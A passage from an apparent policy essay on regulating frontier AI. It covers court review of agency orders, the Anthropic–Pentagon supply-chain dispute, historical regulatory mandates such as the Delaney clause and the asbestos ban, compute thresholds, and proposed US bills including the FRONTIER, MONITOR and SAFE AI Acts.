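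*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) limits how much evidence judges can demand. The FCC had relaxed its limits on owning several newspapers and stations in one area, and an appeals court had blocked the change because the FCC had little data on how it would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the FCC had asked the public for better evidence and received almost none, it had been open about the gaps, and the law imposed no general duty to commission studies. In *Bechtel*, by contrast, the FCC had never looked for evidence.

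In Heron's case, a judge would ask whether the commission had considered something less drastic than a halt, such as releasing the model to vetted laboratories or blocking questions about virology. The judge would also ask whether models already on sale gave the same help, since halting Heron would then achieve little. If the commission had approved an earlier model with similar test results, it would have to acknowledge the change. But it would not have to prove that anyone was going to make a virus, and a judge would not overrule it for treating a one-in-fifty chance as too high. A commission with poor judgement could therefore win on all these points if its lawyers were careful.

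### Orders outside the ordinary rules

Congress can also exempt an agency from most of these checks. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts officials' work under it from the general laws that require public notice of new rules and let judges set aside arbitrary decisions. If the Commerce Secretary had stopped Heron with an export letter like the one he sent Anthropic in June 2026, Larkfield could not have used *State Farm* against him. It could still have raised constitutional claims, such as a lack of due process, or argued that he had plainly exceeded his powers. In the nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court compared the second kind of argument to "a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

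Even where ordinary review applies, judges defer more when an agency cites national security. How much more is uncertain, because two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same company within a month.

In early March 2026, after Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) by two votes to one.

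| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A procurement law for the military (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was there a risk? | No. The Pentagon had no basis to expect covert sabotage | Yes. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and they had stopped it from doing tasks for government users |
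| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand, because nothing was urgent | Prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards were enough |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Part of the difference comes from the statutes. The California district court reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about contract terms. The 2018 Act refers to "any person," which leaves the Pentagon more room, but it still requires a risk that somebody will sabotage or manipulate a product. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority in Washington relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words describe different threats.

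The courts also looked at the facts very differently. The California court went through the Pentagon's paperwork in the manner of *State Farm*. One business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, an official wrote the memo justifying it. Regulations call for the department's intelligence under-secretary to assess the risk, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, did so instead. In a statement to the court on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but a week later he no longer made that claim. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, he wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

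The appeals court gave more weight to the military's uncertainty. The two sides had recently argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation, and the majority accepted that the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same point against the California decision. Thayer supported the government in the Washington case but agrees that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review.

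The Pentagon's worry was reasonable, and nobody disputes that it may buy its AI from someone else. But the evidence in the California ruling suggests that officials settled on the sabotage explanation after they had already decided. It is hard to see why a department that feared sabotage by a company would try to sign a new contract with the same company that week. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* points out that contractors may now be more careful about making such disputes public, which would leave courts and voters with less information.

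On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the victory in California does not remove the designation under the 2018 Act.

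Temporary orders may matter more than final rulings in cases like these. By late March, the California court had suspended the designation it was reviewing. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other one, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Larkfield would need to win at that early stage, because the case in Washington took more than six months even on an expedited schedule, and Heron would probably be out of date by then.

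## When precise mandates fail

Congress has several times written detailed mandates that produced results hardly anyone wanted. One exact instruction kept low-risk pesticides off the market while riskier ones stayed in use, and another stopped the government from banning asbestos. Drafters are tempted to include as much detail as they can because courts enforce an exact instruction much more readily than a duty to serve the public interest.

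### The case for open standards

James Landis, who had helped draft the federal securities laws and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the classic argument for loose mandates in *The Administrative Process* (1938). He thought supervising an industry was a full-time job, which legislators and judges could not do well because they dealt with the industry only now and then. He wrote that one of the ablest administrators he had known had hardly read the statutes he was carrying out. The man assumed the statutes let him deal with the industry's broad problems and looked for his own solutions.

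Broad mandates work only with able administrators. In 1960 James Landis reported on the regulatory agencies for President-elect Kennedy and found long delays and poor appointments. He thought the worst breakdown was at the Federal Power Commission, whose backlog of gas cases was expected to last until 2043. He still mainly recommended better people and stronger chairmen rather than tighter statutes.

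Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, defended broad delegation on democratic grounds in *Prodelegation* (1985). Voters choose a President partly for his policies, and he can deliver them only if agencies have some room to change course. Mashaw also doubted that more detailed statutes would be better, because legislators who have to settle details trade favours over them. The clause that kept Fort Monroe open is an example. On his view, much of what political scientists call coalitional drift is the effect of an election. This argument is persuasive when a new administration publishes its instructions, as the Commerce Department did in 2025, but not when officials give them privately.

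Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, took a position between these and Lowi's. In *The Federal Administrative Agencies* (1962), he accepted that Congress often has to start with a general phrase, but he complained that agencies then failed to make it definite enough for people to predict decisions. The FCC's choices between rival applicants were among his main examples. Lowi blamed Congress. He wanted courts to strike down vague laws, and he wanted the laws that set up agencies to expire after five to ten years so that Congress would have to reconsider them.

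Friendly's position fits the later evidence best. The federal energy regulator wrote a definite merger test itself, and the test stayed stable. The FCC never checked its preference for owners who worked at their stations, but a more detailed statute could easily have contained the same preference. The FCC would then have needed Congress to remove it.

### When a rule is worth writing

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost. Officials writing a rule work out what the law requires before anyone acts, while a regulator or judge applying an open standard works it out afterwards, in each case. A rule therefore costs more to write and less to apply, so it costs less overall if the same question comes up often enough.

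Suppose writing a rule on how to test AI models costs $5 million in studies, hearings and lawsuits. Suppose also that the rule cuts what the regulator and the developer together spend on judging each new model from $1 million to $200,000. The rule saves $800,000 per model, so it pays for itself with the seventh model.

Millions of drivers consult a speed limit every day, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If six developers each release four important models a year, the regulator sees two a month, and the rule must stay useful for just over three months. That is harder than it sounds because the evidence behind a rule starts to age while officials are still writing it, which the table assumes takes eight months.

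| Evidence goes out of date after | Months the rule is useful | Models covered | Saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 16 | 32 | $25.6m | $20.6m gain |
| 12 months | 4 | 8 | $6.4m | $1.4m gain |
| 10 months | 2 | 4 | $3.2m | $1.8m loss |
| 8 months | 0 | 0 | $0 | $5m loss |

Rules about AI are probably becoming outdated faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

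Kaplow's account also gives a reason to write rules for a small industry. He counted everyone who has to work out what the law requires, including people who never come before a regulator. A developer might consult a testing rule dozens of times before a release, for example when it decides whether its own staff may use an unfinished model, and each time the rule saves it some of the work of interpreting a vaguer standard.

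The table leaves out the cost of outdated rules, which stay in force until somebody repeals them. Suppose such a rule is wrong for one model in five and each error costs $10 million. The errors then cost an average of $2 million per model, more than twice what the rule saves.

The result is very different if the rule is cheap to revise. An update that costs $500,000 pays for itself with the first model. Whether a detail belongs in a mandate therefore depends heavily on who can change it. An agency can amend its own test in months, while Congress can take decades to amend a statute.

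### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Representative James Delaney of New York got a clause added to the law on food additives. It forbade officials to treat any additive as safe, at any dose, if it was "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal".

A ban on any amount was sensible when chemists could detect only fairly large traces and knew of few substances that caused cancer. Over the next thirty years they learned to detect far smaller amounts, and high-dose animal tests identified many more carcinogens. In 1987 the appeals court in Washington applied a matching clause on colourings to the dye Orange No. 17. The Food and Drug Administration had estimated its lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion, but the court held that the law allowed no exception for tiny risks.

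Pesticides came under the clause when their residues became concentrated in processed food such as tomato paste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to allow four pesticides that caused cancer in animals because it considered the risk to people negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992) the Ninth Circuit overturned that decision, holding that the clause's wording was clear and that only Congress could change it.

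The clause also protected some of the more dangerous pesticides. A different provision let the EPA weigh risks against benefits for residues in raw food, and many older pesticides already had approval. In 1987 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, warned that the EPA could be refusing new pesticides with a tiny cancer risk while older, riskier ones stayed in use.

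In 1996 Congress, with a unanimous House vote, took pesticide residues out of the Delaney clause and replaced the rule with an open standard, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". It added one exact instruction, an extra tenfold margin of safety for children unless reliable data justify a different one. The Delaney clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it had caused tumours in male rats, while explaining that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

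Unlike the open standards in banking and broadcasting, Delaney's rule could be enforced by ordinary citizens against an agency that wanted to be lenient, as Kathleen Les and her fellow plaintiffs did. Anyone who expects an industry to capture its regulator could reasonably accept some silly results in exchange. But those results became more common as laboratories got better at detecting tiny amounts of carcinogens.

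### The "least burdensome" test

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". It listed seven kinds of restriction, from warning labels to a complete ban, and required the agency to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements".

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered a phased ban on almost all products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would prevent at least 148 cancer deaths at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The judges found that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had skipped the options in between. They also thought the cost was unreasonable for some products, at tens of millions of dollars per life saved.

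The EPA's analysis had gaps, since a warning label or a limit on exposure might have been enough for some products. But after the ruling, the agency had to prove that every less restrictive measure would fail before it could impose a stricter one. A chemical used in 20 products, with six less restrictive options for each, would require 120 comparisons, and a manufacturer could challenge the ban on a product by finding a flaw in only one. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this provision for the next 25 years.

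Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. It kept the open phrase "unreasonable risk" but defined its scope more precisely. The EPA must now ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, though it still considers cost when it chooses the remedy. It must also take account of groups such as children and workers, and meet deadlines. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies were still importing.

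A "least burdensome" requirement is hard to oppose because it looks harmless and few legislators want to argue for needless burdens. Even without one, a court would normally ask whether an AI regulator had considered milder measures than halting a model. A statutory test like the 1976 one would go further and make the regulator prove, before it acted, that each milder measure would fail. Larkfield, the developer in the judicial review example, could propose new safeguards faster than any regulator could test them.

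### The *Benzene* case

Congress left a different gap in the workplace safety law of 1970 by not specifying how large a risk had to be before the government should act on it. The law's goal for toxic substances was ambitious and fairly exact. It required the Secretary of Labor to set the limit that best ensured, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health".

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a policy of setting the lowest feasible limit for any substance that caused cancer and had no known safe level. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four.

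Justice Stevens, writing the main opinion, relied on a phrase elsewhere in the law that defined safety standards as "reasonably necessary or appropriate". He read it as requiring the agency to show first that the existing level posed a "significant risk". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not count, he wrote, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote, but because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the hardest choice to the agency. Justice Marshall, in dissent, accused Stevens of inventing the requirement.

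Stevens's threshold was sensible, and the agency has used one in a thousand as a rough guide ever since. But the agency learned of the requirement only after it had issued the limit. In 1987, after workers had waited nine years, it reissued the same limit with an estimate that a working lifetime at the old level would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. That evidence easily passed the Court's test.

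AI laws have a similar gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill on frontier developers, in the U.S. House in July 2026. Like California's law, it defines the size of a catastrophe exactly but doesn't say how probable one must be for the risk to count. It covers risks that are "foreseeable and material". If it became law, a judge could end up deciding whether a one-in-10,000 chance is material, as Stevens did for benzene.

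### Thresholds for computation

To decide which AI models to cover, legislators in California and New York defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold and counts operations from later fine-tuning as well as the first training run.

Training computation is a useful measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and so can tell early whether the law applies. Officials don't have to judge the model, and lawyers can do little to dispute the count. But like a bank's capital ratio, the amount of computation can stop reflecting the danger it is meant to measure.

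That seems to be happening already. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. He also reported that outsiders had typically overestimated the computation used, and that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra computation.

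The disclosure does not put Anthropic outside these laws. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more training compute than the threshold. One model over the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the FRONTIER Act requires a developer's safety framework to cover only its frontier models, so a very capable Claude model below the threshold could fall outside it. A company that trained all its models efficiently enough to stay below the threshold would not be covered at all.

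Nesov also guesses that the training methods that became available in 2026 improve a model about as much as tripling the computation would. If developers made a gain like that every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and the legal threshold would be about ten times too high to cover it.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act provides for its threshold to become outdated. It creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the threshold at least every two years and set it at the level that best separates dangerous models from the rest, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only lets the Under Secretary "increase" it. Trahan has since revised the bill, but any version that keeps this restriction will prevent the Under Secretary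 from lowering the threshold when efficiency advances call for it.

California's legislators had made a similar mistake in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, cites a projection that the cost of that much computation would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. A state agency could have changed the computation threshold from 2027, but the bill gave no one the power to lower the cost threshold, so it would have covered fewer and fewer models. An early draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but the legislature dropped that clause in summer 2024 after technology companies objected. One of Newsom's reasons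 for the veto was that smaller models might be just as dangerous, a concern the clause would have partly addressed.

The one-way clause has a reasonable purpose, to protect small companies from a regulator who keeps extending her reach. David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, objected in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that it would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, and that leading models use about 10²⁷. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest that 10²⁷ is much too high for many leading models. Sacks's worry about small companies is still fair, but a minimum spending threshold would protect them more directly. The FRONTIER Act already has one, since most of its publication duties fall on developers that have spent at least $1 billion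 on AI in three years.

The EU AI Act handles the problem better. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. This gives officials more discretion, so a timid Commission could designate no models, but the Commission can correct a mistake without new legislation.

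Other measures would not remove the need for revision. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan objects that this misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Testing directly for dangerous abilities is the most relevant approach but is becoming harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the research group METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities that matter for AI research are now harder to measure. Whichever measure a legislature picks in 2027 will probably need replacing before the decade ends.

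### Which details age badly

Numbers and methods tied to the state of a technology become outdated fastest. The Delaney clause depended on how well chemists could detect traces of carcinogens, and the 10²⁶ threshold depends on how efficiently developers train models. In an early example from broadcasting, Congress ordered the radio commission in 1928 to divide licences and transmitting power equally among the country's five zones. The western zone was huge and thinly populated, so the equal split made little sense for engineers or listeners, and Congress repealed the rule in 1936.

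Instructions about how to choose a remedy also work less well over time, even when they contain no numbers. The "least burdensome" requirement caused harm because of how the Fifth Circuit interpreted it, and the EPA couldn't fix that by learning more about asbestos.

Purposes and rankings stay useful longer because they don't depend on instruments. British bank supervisors can keep safety as their first objective whatever new products banks invent. Rules about who bears the burden of proof, when an official must decide and what an agency must publish last for the same reason. The 2016 chemicals law relies on exact provisions of this kind, and its deadlines should still make sense as the science improves.

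Some numbers also go out of date faster than others. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries will mean the same thing in 2040 as it does now. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation was already small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and it shrinks relative to revenue as the company grows. The EU's limit of 3 percent of worldwide turnover rises with revenue.

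## Writing a mandate for an AI oversight body

Three bills would create a regulator for frontier AI inside the US Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

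Maloy is the only Republican behind any of them. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not joined the revision. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so these texts will probably serve as drafts for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. President Trump will be able to veto what it passes.

| Bill | Who checks a model | What a developer needs before release | How the government can stop a model | State laws |
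|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | The developer, an outside auditor and, for the largest developers, an independent verification organization (IVO) | A published report on the model and its risks | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary | Overrides them on transparency, auditing and incident reports |
| FRONTIER, revised | IVOs | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Power to block dangerous models | Keeps stronger ones |
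| MONITOR | IVOs | Government approval | Refusal of approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards | Commerce Secretary can block release or order an emergency halt | Keeps stronger ones |

The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre require a company to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep humans involved in its AI research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for companies to release several generations of models.

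A fourth proposal, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, would only write the testing centre into law, so a secretary could no longer abolish it by memo. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American and competing systems. But the centre lost two directors in 2026, and the secretary would still choose the next one.

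### Who should do the testing?

An IVO is a private auditor that the government licenses to assess AI developers. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, argues that no one can write perfect rules for a technology that changes this fast, and that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would do better. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

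The July FRONTIER text gives IVOs only a weak reason to be careful. The developer hires the IVO. If a catastrophe follows, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The government can revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. This is a real penalty, but it comes after the damage.

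A market for private assessment also makes more sense with many customers than with a few. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another plan that relies on private assessors, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessment could be faster and more independent. It adds that a requirement to pass an assessment is binding only to the extent that the testing centre can keep up. On this point the SAFE AI draft looks better than rival proposals, if Congress pays for the evaluators.

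### The July FRONTIER Act in detail

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a 74-page bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill has most of the parts that the Radio Act of 1927 had.

| Part | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Objective | None, apart from a title that refers to "Federal oversight" |
| Harm | A foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
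| Test for stopping a model | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, who must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule her |
| Independence | The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, with no fixed term |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary, who must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing |
| Funding | No appropriation; fees cover only the cost of registering developers |
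| Publication | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions; developers publish redacted audits |
| Review | One federal district court in Washington, for final orders |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one; none for the Act |

The definitions settle what counts as a catastrophe, but no clause states what the Under Secretary should achieve when, for example, she chooses between licensing three strict auditors and thirty lenient ones. Congress would be repeating an omission from 1927. The definition of harm also misses deaths spread across many incidents. If a model helped with 40 unconnected attacks that killed five people each, 200 people would die and no single incident would reach the threshold.

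The bill's test for stopping a model can be read in two ways. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Taken literally, a small chance that exists today is "present", so the Secretary might be able to halt a model over a one-in-10,000 danger. A judge could instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require signs that disaster is close. The Secretary then couldn't stop a model that would probably help someone finish a weapon in two years. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge would not have to defer to the Secretary's reading.

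The procedure would be a great improvement on the letter that Anthropic received in June 2026. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, set conditions for lifting the order and suggest a fix if one exists. The developer could demand a hearing and get a decision within 30 days.

The provisional order is the weak point. It can last 45 days, during which courts may review it only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary must send it to four congressional committees but need not publish it, so if it lapses the public may never see it. The whole dispute over Anthropic's models took 18 days, so it would have fitted within the 45-day limit.

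The bill also makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other kind of demand, perhaps even a telephone call. But the protection depends on the official's reason. Lutnick's June letter cited use by foreign military intelligence, and an official who gave that reason again could argue that the bill didn't apply.

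### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVOs in the July bill would instead assess whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms this benchmark. The test would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

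Suppose an AI model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits, and its main danger is that someone uses it to start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. At $10 million per life, a little below the figures American agencies use, the loss would be $100 trillion.

| Chance of the epidemic | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 trillion | Fails |
| 0.2% | $200 billion | Exactly balanced |
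| 0.1% | $100 billion | Passes |
| 0.01% | $10 billion | Passes |

Two auditors could agree on the benefits, the deaths and the value of a life, but reach opposite results because one puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. Nobody can yet measure that chance well enough to say which is right. The gap is far wider than the ones experts argue over in utility cases, and the developer would be paying one of the auditors.

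Even with a reliable probability, the test would approve models it shouldn't. At a 0.1 percent chance, the model's benefits exceed the expected loss by $100 billion, so it passes. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance to 0.01 percent, reducing the expected loss by $90 billion. The test would not require the developer to install it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

The test also counts the model's whole benefit, even though an older model might provide most of it. If customers could get $180 billion of the $200 billion from last year's version, releasing the new one gains only $20 billion, which is less than an expected loss of $100 billion.

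The test is right to count benefits, because every useful model carries some risk, and a law that ignored benefits could end up banning things because of dangers too small to matter, as the Delaney clause did. Requiring auditors to write down a probability also gives later reviewers something to criticise. But the calculation would work better as a required disclosure than as the standard for passing.

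Hashim and colleagues do not report whether Trahan's revision kept the test. The revision still relies on IVOs and has no binding federal safety standards, so its auditors will need some benchmark, and any that balances total benefits against total risk will have the same problems.

### Building a mandate from one sentence

A legislature in a hurry might write, "The agency shall advance safe AI in the public interest." Almost any legislator could vote for that sentence, but it would allow the agency to subsidise chatbots, police their political content or do nothing. The changes below improve the sentence one step at a time, and each has a drawback.

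> The agency's primary objective is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. If two measures would prevent it equally well, the agency must choose the one that costs developers and users less.

This approach follows the mandate of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which may pursue competition and growth only in ways that also serve safety. Unlike the "least burdensome" test that stopped the asbestos ban, the second sentence doesn't require the agency to prove that every milder measure would fail. The drawback is that benefits count only in choosing between safeguards. A model's potential to speed up vaccine research wouldn't count in its favor, which is presumably why the July bill's drafters preferred to balance benefits against safety. Later legislators will also want to add their own aims, as Parliament did with Ofgem.

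> Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident or a series of incidents made possible by the same model. A lower probability of harm is enough to justify action when the harm would be more severe.

Under *NAACP v. FPC*, a definition like this would keep the agency from acting on job losses and political bias. People who care about those harms would have to get other laws passed, which is a loss for them.

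The sentence about probability deals with the gap that Justice Stevens had to fill in the *Benzene* case. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol, the appeals court in Washington read a similar sliding scale into the EPA's power to act against fuels that "endanger" health. The scale is still an open standard, but judges could at least use it to reject the claim that a harm must be likely before it counts, a threshold that American bank examiners now face when they seek an order.

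> Before it deploys a covered model, the developer must show that the chance of catastrophic harm is acceptably low.

The burden of proof decides who wins when the evidence is thin, and evidence about new models usually is. The radio commission could refuse to renew Brinkley's licence partly because he had to justify the renewal. Under the 1976 chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency had the burden, and after a court overturned most of its asbestos ban in 1991, it went 25 years without another ban under the same provision.

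The clause delays the benefits. If the $200 billion would arrive evenly over two years, each day of waiting postpones about $270 million. The clause also gives officials something to withhold, which is how the FCC gained so much influence over merging companies. And "acceptably low" again depends on the number that nobody can measure, a problem addressed by a later change, on tripwires.

> The agency has no duty to promote AI or the companies that build it, and belongs to no department that has one.

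All three December bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business and whose testing centre is already "industry's primary point of contact". The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, shows the risk of giving one body both jobs, although separating them helped only partly.

If safety regulation is separated from promotion, no one at the safety agency is responsible for arguing for the technology's benefits. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over safety regulation, to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. A separate agency would also be further from the officials who have classified information about threats, and would need a legal right to see it.

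> The agency decides which models to cover and which test results count as tripwires, and may raise or lower either threshold if it publishes its reasons. A developer may deploy a model 30 days after submitting test results that fall below every tripwire. If a model crosses a tripwire, the developer may not deploy it until the developer has shown that its safeguards work and the agency has agreed in writing.

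This approach replaces the probability with things testers can observe, such as how much a model improves an untrained person's success at a dangerous laboratory task. The 1991 banking law is the precedent, and Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows why the agency should be able to change the measure. Letting the agency lower thresholds as well as raise them avoids the one-way clause in the July FRONTIER text.

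The 30-day rule is adapted from drug regulation. Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The country's protection from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, therefore depended on one reviewer, Frances Kelsey, who kept restarting the 60-day period by asking for more data. In 1962 Congress began to require approval for every new drug. The draft requires approval only above a tripwire, so most releases would not have to wait for an official. Developers will train their models to stay just under the tripwires, and the agency will have to keep changing the tests.

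> The agency must publish each decision, with its reasons and test results, within 30 days. It may leave out details that would help an attacker, but must send those details to Congress.

Published decisions let researchers notice the drift in utility returns and gave Susan Bechtel a criterion to challenge. But publication also makes officials write more cautiously, and companies will share less with an agency that publishes what it learns. If a safeguard has a flaw, the agency may need to wait longer than 30 days to publish so the developer can fix it.

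> Developers must pay a yearly levy set by this Act, and the agency must spend it on testing.

If five developers each spent only the minimum for the July bill's top tier, about $3.3 billion a year, a levy of half a percent on that spending would raise about $83 million, roughly the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. The words "must spend" are needed because a director could otherwise leave protected money unused. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next instalment, and that summer Congress nearly halved the cap on the bureau's funding.

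Industry funding also makes a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, including Countrywide. An AI developer couldn't switch regulators as Countrywide did, but it could threaten to spend less in the country.

> Anyone may sue to obtain a decision or finding that the agency must publish under this Act. A state, or an organisation that would bear losses from an accident, may sue if the agency misses a deadline.

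Outsiders can correct a lenient regulator, as the church that challenged the Mississippi station WLBT and the plaintiffs who enforced the Delaney clause did. The July text lets state attorneys general sue developers, but gives nobody a way to make the Secretary act. The proposed clause separates suits for information from suits over missed deadlines because plaintiffs would still need a concrete injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted that people are injured when they can't get information a law entitles them to, though some lower courts now also ask what they needed it for. A hospital that sues over a missed deadline has a weaker case, because a possible accident is hard to present as an injury. Developers could also use either kind of suit to harass a competitor.

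> The agency's power to restrict models expires after five years unless Congress renews it. Any part of this Act that overrides state law expires at the same time.

Lowi wanted expiry dates so that Congress would have to review what it had created. But a law with an expiry date can lapse because a bargain fails, as Section 215 of the Patriot Act did, and the protection then ends too. Tying the two sentences together gives developers a reason to want renewal, since they dislike complying with fifty sets of state rules.

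The July bill had no such link. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill's override of state laws would take effect immediately and never end, while the market for private auditors would take years to set up. If Congress leaves stronger state laws alone, as the December bills do, the second sentence would have no effect and expiry would become riskier for the public.

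### Testing the draft

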